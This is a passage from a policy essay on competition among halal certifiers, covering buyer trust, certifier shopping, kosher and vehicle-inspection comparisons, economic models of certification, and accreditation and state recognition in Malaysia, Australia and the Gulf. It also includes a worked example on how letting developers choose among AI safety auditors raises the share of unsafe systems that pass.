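Hopkins and colleagues explain buyers' reliance on shops with the economic idea of a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they want to continue dealing with each other. A butcher who sells false halal meat risks losing a regular customer and, once word gets around, much of the neighbourhood's business. Reputation probably matters to the trade, since halal retailers told Hopkins that they depend heavily on it and on word of mouth. Hopkins and colleagues also cite an Australian study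 by Nath and others (2013) in which religious consumers used word of mouth and a shop's standing in the community to decide where and what to buy.

The threat of losing customers works only if customers learn of violations. They cannot detect a missed prayer, and a butcher who buys from a wholesaler may not know of it either. Within a community, one person's visit to a slaughterhouse can inform hundreds of others, but a mistaken belief that a shop is reliable can spread just as easily.

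### Leaving the market

Hardly any of the research covers people who have left the market. Hopkins surveyed only people who had bought halal meat in the previous year, which excludes anyone who had stopped buying it before then. The people who leave are the hardest to find, and their absence could make halal buyers look more trusting than Muslims as a whole.

The Vienna experiment comes closest because it let people refuse to buy. Each participant ranked the packets, then placed a marker in the ranking to show which ones they would be willing to buy. Meixner and colleagues could then set the scale so that only packets that scored above zero were worth buying.

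The researchers' average estimates imply that most people would need a logo to buy the chicken. The best possible packet without one was Austrian, cost €3.50 a kilo and had the words "Halal slaughtered". It scores about −0.2, slightly too low for a sale. The same chicken with a logo instead of those words scores about 1.4. However, the researchers did about a third of the interviews in mosques, so less religious people might have been more willing to buy the packet without a logo.

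These buyers were rejecting meat with no logo, not meat whose logo another certifier disputed. Someone who no longer believed any logo would be in a similar position and might stop buying packaged halal meat, but conflicting labels would rarely destroy trust so completely. The Belgian evidence suggests that buyers with milder doubts would turn to the butcher, where distrustful buyers were more likely to pay extra.

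People who are not strict about halal could easily switch to ordinary chicken if certified meat becomes too confusing or expensive. A survey for the Austrian interior ministry, which Meixner and colleagues cite, found that 43% of Muslims in Austria were strict about buying halal food. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the others switch.

### Do conflicting labels lower confidence?

Many writers say that multiple halal standards lower buyers' confidence, but they rarely test this. Fulcrum's *Unifying Halal Product Certification* attributes lower trust and lower halal consumption to the lack of common standards in Southeast Asia. Al-Mahmood and Fraser conclude that different standards make it hard for American Muslims to know what a certifier has approved. That is plausible, but they interviewed certifiers, not buyers. Meixner and colleagues call the variety of labels confusing, although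 their participants saw only one logo. Hopkins surveyed buyers, but asked about the design of a future certificate, not their confidence in existing ones.

Different rules, fraud and general distrust often occur in the same market, so their effects are hard to separate. *Artificial Intelligence in Religious Certification*, a review of digital tools for halal certification, discusses both counterfeit certificates and differing rules on stunning, then attributes lower confidence to "these inconsistencies". Counterfeits alone could lower a buyer's confidence, even if every certifier used the same standard. Hopkins attributes fraud partly to having too many contradictory certificates. If so, conflicting standards could reduce trust indirectly by making fraud easier, even among buyers who don't mind that the rules differ.

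The Belgian surveys have a similar limitation. They measured how much people trusted halal meat and those who control it, but a distrustful buyer might have been thinking of rival certifiers, a dishonest wholesaler or supermarkets in general.

Some evidence also suggests that public disagreement does not always drive buyers away. Dialrel, a European research project on religious slaughter, describes a continuing debate in Norway between the Muslim community and the authorities about the halal market. It credits the debate with high consumer trust and a more transparent market. This is one interpretation of one country, and trust might have been high for other reasons. A debate with the authorities is also different from two logos that contradict each other in a shop.

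An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would show randomly chosen halal buyers the same packet of certified chicken and ask how much they trusted it and whether they would buy it. Some would see only the packet. Others would also learn that another certifier, which forbids stunning, rejects the chicken, that another certifier with the same rules as the one on the packet had found dead birds on the line, or that an unrelated company had sold counterfeit halal meat. None of the American, Austrian, Belgian, British or Malaysian studies makes this comparison.

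If hearing about the ban on stunning lowered trust as much as hearing about the counterfeit meat, buyers would be mistaking a difference in rules for a sign of dishonesty, and a clearer label might correct that. If trust fell only when buyers heard about the dead birds or the counterfeit meat, a single standard would do little to raise confidence, and certifiers would do better to spend the money on inspectors.

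## When the seller chooses the certifier

Buyers see a halal logo on the packet, but the seller chooses which certifier issues it and pays the fee. Certifier shopping, which people in AI policy also call evaluator shopping, means choosing the certifier or auditor most likely to approve at the lowest cost. The usual argument is that this ruins standards because strict certification costs sellers more than lax certification and buyers don't pay extra for strictness. Sellers would therefore go to lenient certifiers, and strict certifiers would have to relax or lose business.

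Each seller has to make a comparison. The strict label is worth taking only if its extra sales value exceeds its extra fees and compliance costs:

V(strict) − V(lax) > [F(strict) − F(lax)] + [C(strict) − C(lax)]

V is what the seller earns in a year from selling under a label, before paying for certification. F is the certifier's fee. C is the cost of complying, which might include a slower production line, extra slaughtermen or separate storage.

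Suppose a processor sells 200 tonnes of chicken a year. Strict certification costs it £30,000 a year (£12,000 in fees and £18,000 in compliance), and lax certification costs £8,000 (£5,000 in fees and £3,000 in compliance). The strict label therefore has to bring in at least £22,000 more a year. The processor could get that by charging 11p more per kilo. If it makes £1 profit a kilo, it could instead keep its price and sell 22 tonnes (11%) more. If buyers would pay only 5p more per kilo and bought no more chicken, the processor would be £12,000 a year worse off with the strict certifier than with the lax one.

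Strict rules and rigorous inspection both cost money, so a seller can save by choosing a certifier that is more lenient on either. A seller whose customers accept stunning can choose the Halal Food Authority (HFA) and give them what they want at a lower price, but a seller that picks a certifier because its inspector rarely turns up is deceiving its customers. Buyers can hardly ever see how well a certifier inspects, so they are more likely to pay extra for strict rules than for rigorous inspection.

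### How well the argument fits the halal trade

In most of the halal trade, sellers choose and pay their certifier, although exporters can use only certifiers that the importing country accepts. Strict certification seems to cost more. A survey of French certifiers by Saphirnews, a news site, found that some audit an abattoir once a year or just test for pork, while others have inspectors present whenever halal meat is being produced. Some had only an office for paperwork. AVS, a strict French certifier, employs more than 100 people, 80% of them in inspection.

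L'Express (2012) reported that French certifiers charged between 2 and 20 euro cents per kilo. For 200 tonnes of meat a year, that is €4,000 to €40,000. If the strict certifiers are the expensive ones, the price gap is even larger than in the imaginary example. L'Express also found inspectors employed by the abattoir they inspected. This probably saves money but gives the inspectors a reason to overlook problems.

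A strict certifier can raise the cost further by requiring exclusivity. AVS requires brands to certify all their products with it, so a manufacturer can't put the AVS label on its best-known sausage and use a cheaper certifier for the rest. Butchers under contract may sell only AVS-certified meat, but AVS monitors them for free.

The Malaysian coffee experiment, in which buyers valued six countries' certificates almost equally, suggests that buyers may not reward strictness. In WAtoday's *‘We have become our own food scientists’*, published in July 2025, an anonymous Australian manufacturer said that some certifiers undercut each other, issue certificates without proper checks or mislead people about their own standards. The manufacturer also said that some approve suppliers even where pork products could contaminate halal food, and asked why a non-Muslim business would pay for a thorough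 process when another certifier offered a lax and cheap one.

This is one person's account, it names no certifier, and a manufacturer that pays for careful checks would benefit if its competitors had to pay for them too. But the account fits the market. Industry insiders estimate that about 30 certifiers compete for domestic business in Australia. Anyone can start one, and each can write its own standard.

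Some Australian buyers try to tell certifiers apart. Mohamed Omran started a WhatsApp group in which about 1,000 Muslims in Sydney ask each other whether particular products are halal. If a certifier's mistakes become known there, its label could lose value. But members mostly see packets, ingredient lists and rumours, so a missed inspection could easily go unnoticed.

By the argument above, a race to the bottom should have made the Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) relax its rules or shrink, because most of its competitors are more lenient about stunning. Instead it has remained one of Britain's two main certifiers. *The Value of the Halal Sector to the UK Economy*, a report for the HMC by Lever, Dastgir and Fuseini, notes that some supermarkets in areas with many Muslims now have fresh halal meat counters, mainly with HMC certification. This is surprising, because slaughterhouses in Defra's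 survey reported no direct sales of unstunned chicken to supermarkets. The counters may buy through wholesalers or sell mostly other meat.

The HFA originally certified only unstunned meat, then became the first British certifier to approve stunning. According to a study that Fuseini and colleagues cite, it approved stunning for animal welfare reasons, while still competing with the HMC for customers who wanted unstunned meat. Competition seems to have produced a strict and a lenient part of the market, with the HFA active in both, rather than a simple decline in standards.

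The HMC can survive because its main rule is easy to understand and some buyers care a great deal about it. For a butcher near a mosque whose imam recommends only the HMC, the label may easily be worth more than it costs, but a supermarket in a town with few Muslims may gain nothing from it. The HMC's success shows that buyers reward a strict rule, but it is weaker evidence that they reward rigorous inspection. A certifier that copied the HMC's rules but made half as many visits could charge less, and its customers might not notice for years.

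People in the trade disagree about whether it needs more competition. In Salaam Gateway's *Seeking accountability and transparency* (2020), Shoeeb Riaz of the UK's Halal Trust complained that established certifiers had kept out newcomers with the help of corruption, and expected competition to lower prices and improve service. Moulana Navlakhi of the South African National Halaal Authority worried more about private, profit-making certifiers that are accountable to nobody, and noted that most South African certifiers belong to communities or religious bodies.

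Both could be right, because "service" here means service to the seller. A processor benefits from a quick reply, a low fee and an inspector who doesn't hold up production. None of these makes the inspector more likely to notice a dead bird, and a certifier that competes on all of them may struggle to inspect properly.

### Kosher certifiers

American kosher certification is probably the best evidence that certifiers can compete fiercely and still be reliable. Private agencies inspect kosher food, which is food that Jewish law permits, and license their symbols much as halal certifiers do. Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) summarises the history he told at length in *Kosher* (2013). In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Some trade and consumer groups put the figure as high as 65%. By the late 1930s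 the city and state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses.

More than 300 private agencies now certify kosher food in the United States, and Lytton considers their certification highly reliable. The largest, the Orthodox Union, certifies half a million products a year. It investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol and acts on about 50 of them. Between 2005 and 2010, New York State's inspectors made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 industrial kosher plants. They found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law and issued 16 warnings.

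Lytton gives several reasons why competition did not drive standards down:

- Manufacturers want a certificate that buyers trust, because it increases sales. One marketing director credited OU certification with $2.2 million in extra yogurt sales in two months.
- The agencies compete on reputation. The OU won business from freelance rabbis partly by paying its own rabbis a fixed salary, whether or not they approved a product.
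- Agencies depend on each other's work. If one wrongly certifies vanilla extract, every ice cream made with it may stop being kosher, so the agency that certifies the ice cream has a good reason to check.
- Five agencies control more than 80% of the market, which makes it easier to agree on a minimum standard and warn each other about anyone who falls below it.
- Religious Jews are only 8% of kosher buyers, but they watch the labels closely, telephone the agencies about mistakes and tell their friends.

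Lytton also emphasises the staff's religious commitment. Many believe that causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food is a serious sin. They meet their customers in the synagogue, so a rabbi who did careless work would risk his standing there as well as a contract.

The halal trade shares some of these strengths, including committed staff and, in places, very attentive buyers. Britain also has two dominant certifiers, but they disagree about stunning and could not easily agree on a common minimum standard. Certifiers probably depend less on each other for fresh meat, which often goes from a slaughterhouse to a butcher without becoming an ingredient in anything else.

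The kosher experience is more encouraging for halal biscuits than for halal chicken. Kosher certification improved mainly as packaged food became popular. An inspector can approve a factory's ingredients and equipment, and the cost is spread over tens or hundreds of thousands of packets. Meat needs a trained slaughterman and constant supervision, so cheating saves much more on each item.

The figures on errors are also less conclusive than they look. The OU reported its own numbers, which include only problems that somebody noticed. The state inspectors were independent, but budget cuts in 2011 left their division with only a director. Lytton admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and describes failures elsewhere. For example, a private auditor gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine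 people.

### What economic theory predicts

Economists have built models in which competition makes certifiers more informative and others in which it makes them less honest. The models differ mainly in what certifiers and sellers can do.

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models certifiers that learn a product's quality and choose how much to reveal. A monopoly certifier reveals only whether the product meets some minimum standard, yet it can keep much of the gain from certification. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. In the halal trade, a single certifier might print only "halal" on every packet, while a competitor could win customers by also stating whether the animal was stunned. But certifiers in this model commit in advance to what they will reveal, so they cannot win a client by promising to overlook a problem.

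*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models a certifier that sellers can bribe. The certifier stays honest only if the future profit it would lose by being caught exceeds the bribe. Suppose honest certification earns £100,000 a year in profit across the market, and a certifier caught lying loses four years of its share. A monopolist would lose £400,000, but one of five equal competitors would lose only £80,000. A bribe of £100,000 could tempt any of the five, but not the monopolist. Price competition worsens the problem by reducing the future profit at stake. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

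This case for monopoly depends on buyers catching a certifier that lies. In Strausz's model, buyers discover a product's true quality after consuming it and stop trusting any certifier that lied. Halal buyers can't tell from eating chicken whether it is halal. A monopoly certifier that was unlikely to be exposed would therefore risk little by taking bribes, even if it expected large profits for decades.

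*Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows that a certifier may not want a reputation for perfect accuracy. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier because buyers will believe it, but sellers of bad products will pay only if they have some chance of being certified. A certifier that wants fees from both therefore aims to be fairly accurate, but not too accurate.

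In Bouvard and Levy's model, the effect of a competitor depends on how many certificates a seller can hold. If a seller can hold only one, good sellers choose the more reputable certifier and competition encourages accuracy. If sellers can hold several, the certifiers share the same clients and become less accurate than a monopolist would be. AVS's exclusive contracts might therefore help keep certifiers accurate, even though they raise costs for manufacturers. Like Strausz, though, Bouvard and Levy assume that people eventually learn the product's true quality.

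A seller who shops among certifiers can mislead buyers even when every certifier is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) model this for credit ratings, which are opinions about how likely a borrower is to repay, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the seller of an investment can look at several ratings and publish only the best, so the published rating is too high on average. If the agencies' errors follow a bell curve, the better of two ratings averages about 0.6 standard deviations too high, and the best of five about 1.2.

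The bias grows when products are harder to assess. Agencies give almost identical ratings to a simple investment, so the seller gains little by shopping and may as well publish them all. Their ratings of a complex investment differ more, and beyond a certain point the seller gains by hiding the worse rating. With more agencies, the seller has more ratings to choose from. The published rating misleads only buyers who don't realise how much shopping has taken place, because the others can discount it.

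Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add dishonest agencies and investors who take ratings at face value. An agency may inflate a rating to win business, and the seller can refuse to buy a rating it dislikes and go elsewhere. They find that a market with two agencies is often less efficient than a monopoly, even though two could in principle give investors more information, because the seller can shop for the better rating and sell to the trusting investors. They cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

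Halal buyers who accept any logo resemble the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings. The more of them there are, the less a lenient certifier risks. Bolton and colleagues show that making sellers pay before they see the rating would remove the agency's reason to inflate it. Sellers could still hide bad ratings unless they had to publish every rating they requested.

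### Competing vehicle inspectors

The best measurements of how competition affects inspectors come from vehicle emissions tests. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can compete on leniency but not on price. Most drivers want to pass, and a satisfied driver may come back for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests done between 2007 and 2010 at 11,423 garages and other test sites.

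About 93% of cars passed. Bennett and colleagues estimated that each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Some of their estimates allowed for differences between cars and neighbourhoods. The increase is small, but because so few cars fail, it amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, so strict garages lost customers.

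Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for some innocent reason, but several comparisons suggest that competition is to blame:

- Test sites that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier, but had almost no effect on newer ones. A stricter test made results for newer cars harder to fake.
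- Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate of a new garage by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established one. New garages need customers most.
- Competition made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

Evidence from Chile suggests that most of the harm from competition between inspectors comes when a second one enters. Chile's government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to measure what happened when a new firm entered. The chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars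 as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

The increase was largest where a firm had previously been the only one in the area, and further competitors added much less. This could explain why the effect in New York looks so small, since most garages there already had competitors. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has several inspection firms, they found almost no effect. They recommend giving each area to a single firm and making firms compete for the contract instead of for drivers.

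Drivers have less reason to want a strict inspector than halal buyers do. A driver pays for the test, benefits from a false pass and breathes only a tiny share of the extra pollution, whereas someone who buys halal chicken wants it to be halal. The figures from New York and Chile therefore probably overstate how much competition would loosen a halal certifier's standards when buyers are attentive. Some dangers from AI are more like pollution, because a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack harms people who never bought it.

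### One pass, any pass, all passes

Certifier shopping can let unsafe products through even if no auditor is lenient. Suppose a government licenses five AI safety auditors and lets a developer release a system once any of them passes it. Each auditor wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

The developer of an unsafe system can go from one auditor to the next until one passes it. If there are five auditors, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing the system, the chance that all five correctly fail it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one wrongly passes it is therefore 41%, about four times the error rate of a single auditor.

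The meaning of a pass also depends on how many systems are unsafe. Suppose that 200 systems out of 1,000 are unsafe. If the government assigns each system to one auditor at random, 720 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass, so 2.7% of the systems with a pass are unsafe. If developers can use whichever auditor will pass their system, practically all 800 safe systems pass, but so do 82 unsafe ones, and the share of passed systems that are unsafe rises to 9.3%.

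| What a system needs | Safe systems that pass, out of 800 | Unsafe systems that pass, out of 200 | Share of passed systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from one assigned auditor | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| A pass from any of the five | 800 | 82 | 9.3% |
| Passes from at least three of the five | 793 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Passes from all five | 472 | Almost none | 0.0004% |

Shopping does this damage because the developer can hide the failures. Someone who knows that one auditor failed a system and another passed it should put the chance that it is unsafe at 20%, the same as before the audits. If two auditors failed it and one passed it, the chance is 69%. A buyer who sees only the pass cannot tell either system from one that passed its first audit.

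Requiring all five auditors to agree would stop almost every unsafe system, but it would block many safe ones. A safe system has a 90% chance of passing each audit and therefore only a 59% chance of passing all five, so 328 of the 800 safe systems would fail at least one. Developers would have to delay or redesign these systems, and might press auditors to be less strict. Requiring three passes out of five does much better on these numbers, because three auditors would have to make a mistake to produce the wrong result.

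These results are too optimistic if auditors share the same mistakes. Suppose that 10 of the 200 unsafe systems have a flaw that none of the five can detect, perhaps because they all use the same test. The auditors are as accurate as before on the other 190. All 10 flawed systems now pass under every rule:

| What a system needs | Share unsafe with independent errors | Share unsafe with 10 undetectable flaws |
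|---|---|---|
| A pass from one assigned auditor | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| A pass from any of the five | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Passes from at least three of the five | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Passes from all five | 0.0004% | 2.1% |

Performance drops the most under the rule requiring all five passes, which had looked almost perfect. It is now worse than requiring three, because it still rejects hundreds of safe systems but does not catch the undetectable flaws.

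In the extreme case, all five auditors have a 10% error rate and make exactly the same mistakes. The developer then gains nothing by shopping around, because every auditor gives the same verdict. Under every rule, 2.7% of the systems that pass are unsafe, so if the government requires five passes, it pays for five audits that protect the public no better than one.

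## Who approves the certifiers

Buyers cannot watch a certifier at work, but another organisation can do it for them. Many halal certifiers already answer to a government or an accreditor, mostly because meat crosses borders and importing countries want to know who approved it. There are four main arrangements, and they solve different problems:

| Arrangement | How it works | What it can fix | What remains |
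|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of competence | An outside body checks a certifier's staff, procedures and independence | Careless inspection | Different rules |
| Recognition by an importing state | A government lists the foreign certifiers whose certificates it accepts | Careless inspection, and different rules for goods sent to that country | Different rules everywhere else |
| Mutual recognition | Two governments accept each other's certificates | The cost of certifying twice | Different rules, which both sides agree to tolerate |
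| A single state certifier | Only the government, or bodies it controls, may certify | Different rules within the country | Careless inspection, unless somebody checks the state |

### Accreditation of competence

An accreditor of competence audits the certifier rather than the food. It checks whether the certifier has qualified inspectors, keeps proper records and treats its clients consistently. ISO 17065 is an international standard for bodies that certify products of any kind, and the Gulf states have added one for halal certifiers, GSO 2055-2. The Halal Monitoring Committee (HMC) has approval from the GCC Accreditation Centre (GAC), which serves the Gulf states. To prepare for the assessment, HMC aligned its procedures with the standards, trained its employees and ran internal audits.

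Such checks can make inspection more rigorous. If a certifier quietly halved its slaughterhouse visits, an accreditor that reviewed the visit records could notice the change at its next audit.

Accreditation doesn't make certifiers agree about rules. The Halal Certification Organisation (HCO), which accepts non-lethal stunning, also has GAC accreditation, according to BRCGS's *Halal Certification Organisation Ltd. (HCO)*. The same accreditor has therefore approved one certifier that would pass a stunned lamb and another that would fail it. Both approvals are consistent with the Gulf standard for halal food. Fuseini and colleagues note that the standard permits some methods of stunning, and a certifier that permits none can still comply. A government that licensed AI safety auditors for competence alone could likewise approve two that disagree about rules.

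Many certifiers have no accreditation of this kind. In 2020, Navlakhi of the South African National Halaal Authority told Salaam Gateway that only about 50 certifiers worldwide were certified to ISO standards. The International Halal Accreditation Forum (IHAF), a Dubai-based association of accreditors, put the total at more than 120.

Accreditation also shows only that a certifier met the minimum standard. Riaz of the UK's Halal Trust suggested grading certifiers, so that a manufacturer could see that one had an A and another a C. Grades would reward good certifiers if buyers or importing countries took them into account. Otherwise they might help a manufacturer find the most lenient accredited certifier.

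### Recognition by an importing country

Malaysia runs one of the most influential systems for recognising foreign certifiers. Nobody may describe an imported product as halal there unless JAKIM, the government's Islamic affairs department, recognises the body that certified it. The business consultancy Emerhub describes the procedure in its guide *JAKIM-recognized foreign halal certification bodies*. JAKIM assesses each applicant against Malaysia's halal standard, MS 1500, and the country's rules for managing certification. If the certifier passes, the government adds it to a legal list for two years, during which it must file annual reports and accept inspections. For meat, JAKIM and the veterinary department also inspect and approve each plant.

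By 30 January 2026 JAKIM recognised 94 certifiers in about 48 countries, up from 66 in 2018. ChemLinked's *P.U. (A) 184 Trade Descriptions (Certification and Marking of Halal) (Amendment)* (2026) records the addition of a Ugandan certifier in May. In the Gulf, Oman will reject certificates from bodies it has not designated, starting in July 2027, according to Times of Oman's *Oman to reject halal certificates from non-designated bodies starting July 2027* (2026).

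A certifier can lose recognition because it does its job badly or because it follows the wrong rules. JAKIM delisted South Africa's Muslim Judicial Council Halaal Trust for doing its job badly. Mohedeen reported for Athlone News that the trust had failed an external audit for the first time in 19 years, and that insufficient expertise was one of three areas of concern.

New Zealand's trouble in 2005 was over a new Malaysian standard, which required that an animal die from a single halal cut and that nobody interfere with it before it was dead. Fuseini and colleagues cite a review that found JAKIM delisted a New Zealand certifier for apparently approving thoracic sticking, a cut into the chest that speeds up bleeding. According to a briefing in Scoop's *Malaysia Halal Plant Registration*, New Zealand complained that Malaysia had audited its plants without formally telling it about the new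 standard. New Zealand's certifiers maintained that the meat met Islamic law. Halal Focus reports that the number of approved plants quickly fell from 42 to two.

The usual estimate of lost exports, up to $53 million, probably covers both Australia and New Zealand. Fuseini and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the delisting of the New Zealand certifier, but an older article on Halal Focus gives US$53 million as the combined loss of Australian and New Zealand producers. New Zealand's sales figures fit the older article better. According to BusinessDesk's *NZ gains traction on access to Malaysia’s halal market*, the country's meat sales to Malaysia fell from NZ$76 million in 2004 to NZ$24.2 million in the year to September 2006, a drop of NZ$51.8 million, or roughly US$34 million at the time.

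The two governments signed an agreement in December 2010, after New Zealand introduced official standards for halal certification. The agreement allowed New Zealand to continue stunning every animal before slaughter. Sales had already recovered to NZ$60.8 million a year by then, but beef exports were still below their old level in 2011.

An importing state can change what foreign certifiers do because it can refuse the meat, a power that shoppers lack. But the state may have other interests. Indonesia later announced that it would stop recognising both of New Zealand's certifiers, and Halal Focus mentions speculation among New Zealand farmers that Indonesia and Malaysia wanted a share of the trade. Nobody has proved this, but a certifier that loses recognition can't easily tell whether the reason was religious or commercial.

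### British certifiers abroad

Stricter certifiers do not necessarily get more recognition. Fuseini and colleagues reproduce a table, first published in 2016, that shows which importing countries recognised each of seven British certifiers. The United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore all recognised the Halal Food Authority (HFA), which accepts stunning. Only the Emirates recognised the HMC. None of the four countries recognised any of the other five certifiers, of which three accepted stunning and two did not.

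The position has changed since then:

- The Halal Food Authority now names recognition by bodies in Saudi Arabia and Thailand as well. Indonesia is missing from its list, so it may have lost that approval.
- The HMC's approval from the GAC lets its clients sell in the Middle East. When it announced this, it described itself as the only British certifier approved to export fresh and frozen halal meat. The announcement mentions no approval from Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore.
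- The HCO, which was not in the old table, has accreditation from Indonesia and registration in Singapore, Thailand, Morocco and several Gulf states.

A certifier may be missing from a country's list because it failed or because it never applied. Navlakhi explained that JAKIM recognised three of South Africa's six or seven certifiers, and that the others either could not meet its standards or had no clients who exported. Much of the HMC's work is with British butchers and restaurants, which need no foreign approval. A shopper in Birmingham therefore cannot judge the HMC and the HFA by counting the countries that recognise them.

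### Australia's two systems

Australia's government supervises the halal certification of red meat for export, but not for the domestic market. The Department of Agriculture describes the export programme in *Exporting halal red meat and products*. An abattoir needs an approved plan that names its certifiers, covers the importing country's requirements and sets out how it will keep halal meat separate during production, storage and transport. The department regularly audits the abattoir against this plan.

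The department has approved 27 certifiers for red meat exports, according to the anthropologist Eva Nisa's article *Global Halal Standardisation and Muslim Diversity*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Government supervision doesn't make these certifiers interchangeable, because some importing countries have requirements that not all 27 can meet.

Lamb shipped to Kuala Lumpur as halal therefore gets more official scrutiny than lamb sold as halal in Sydney, partly because many governments in countries without a Muslim majority treat halal certification as a religious matter that the state should stay out of. They make an exception for exports because foreign governments demand it.

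An Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended that the government consider applying the export standard to domestic goods, and that the industry consider creating a single certification authority with one national trademark, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. The first proposal would have raised the minimum standard without banning stricter labels, while the second would have required certifiers to give up their own marks. Neither had ended the competition by July 2025, when WAtoday described the domestic market as chaotic. Talks on a minimum domestic standard were due in September 2025, but nobody seems to have published an outcome.

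### Why one global standard became several

Certifiers and governments have tried for decades to agree on a single halal standard. The World Halal Council, an association of certifiers founded in 1999, spent years working on one. Malaysia published its own in 2000. The Gulf states founded a standards organisation, the GSO, in 2001. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation's standards institute, SMIIC, followed in 2010. Malaysia had been certifying food in some form since 1974, and Indonesia since 1991. Nisa argues that these two countries' standards were better established than SMIIC's or the GSO's, and that various countries had already adopted them.

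None of these standards replaced the others, and they still differ on slaughter. According to Fuseini and colleagues, the Gulf standard accepted machine slaughter of poultry in 2020, but Malaysia and SMIIC no longer did. The Malaysian researcher Hasbullah Othman says in FoodNavigator-Asia's *3 crucial steps to harmonise halal standards across regions* (2025) that common standards are nearly impossible because countries disagree about additives and slaughter, though most ban pork and alcohol.

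Governments also have reasons to keep their own rules. Halal Focus argued around 2007 that adopting a global standard would mean giving up sovereign rights, and that certifiers feared it would weaken their own standing. A government that adopts a new standard can still apply its old one to imports, and exporters then have to meet both.

Accreditors have multiplied in much the same way. IHAF was meant to bring them together. But in May 2024, Halal Focus reported, a second group, the Islamic Forum for Halal Accreditation Bodies, held its first executive meeting in Riyadh. Saudi and Gulf accreditors took its two top posts. A certifier whose clients export widely has to deal with many such bodies. The HCO has three accreditations and is registered with eight other authorities, which adds to its costs and presumably to its fees.

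At an industry conference in 2007, Habib M'Nasria, a McDonald's executive, suggested a compromise in which all countries would share a minimum standard on basic matters such as pork and alcohol, and each would add its own rules on disputed ones such as stunning. No country would have to change its position on slaughter. An abattoir exporting to several countries would still have to check all the additions, but it could find them in one document.

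Mutual recognition requires even less, because each country keeps its whole standard and agrees to accept the other's certificates. SFDA, the Saudi food authority, signed such an agreement with JAKIM, partly because it believed the more than 400 halal certificates in use worldwide were damaging the credibility of halal marks. But ten countries negotiating in pairs would need 45 agreements, whereas each would sign only once to join a single scheme. Agreements in pairs also let in goods made under rules the importing country would not allow at home, unless it insists on exceptions.

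Even neighbouring countries can be slow to cooperate on halal certification. Indonesia and Malaysia have different requirements for slaughter, and in December 2026 they were still preparing to set up a joint halal council, according to Republika's *Indonesia-Malaysia Siapkan Pembentukan Dewan Halal* (2026).

### A single certifier in Malaysia

Malaysia used to have competing halal labels. Buang and Mahmod (2012), in *Isu dan Cabaran Badan Pensijilan Halal di Malaysia*, describe private companies and associations that issued certificates alongside JAKIM and the state religious authorities. The main complaint was that the number of certifiers confused Muslim consumers. Since January 2012, the law has allowed only JAKIM and the states' Islamic councils to certify Malaysian products.

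The change made labels much clearer. A shopper can look for one official logo on Malaysian products, and imports must carry the name of a certifier that JAKIM recognises. But a single standard also removes choice. MS 1500 permits some stunning, and a Malaysian who objects to stunning can no longer look for a stricter private certifier's logo on local chicken.

A widely trusted logo gives fraudsters a reason to forge it. In December 2020 Malaysian newspapers reported that a cartel had spent years smuggling in uncertified meat, putting false halal logos on it and bribing officials to ignore it. If the reports were right, the main failure was at ports and warehouses, and better audits of certified plants would not have prevented it. Competing certifiers probably would not have stopped the smuggling either, but the scandal shows that a state monopoly on certification does not prevent fraud.

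Enforcement in Malaysia was divided long before the scandal. Buang and Mahmod explain that the trade ministry had the power to act against false logos, and that JAKIM's officers could take part only if the ministry appointed them. The government had announced a Halal Act to give JAKIM its own powers, but the constitution leaves Islamic matters to the states, which made a national law difficult.

The same complaints continued in 2026. Hamid (2026), in *Wajibkan sijil halal rumah sembelihan*, reported a call to make halal certificates compulsory for slaughterhouses and to bring enforcement of poultry slaughter under JAKIM. Rahim and Sumali (2026), in *Segerakan Dasar Halal Negara*, reported a call for a national policy to coordinate the ministries and agencies involved. Standards Malaysia (2025) does check JAKIM's competence, by accrediting it as a product certifier, but it is part of the same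 government.

### Pork in certified sweets

Indonesia has one official halal certificate, but three organisations have a part in issuing it. An inspection body audits the product, the Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI) rules on whether it is halal, and a government agency, BPJPH, issues the certificate. BPJPH also supervises products after certification.

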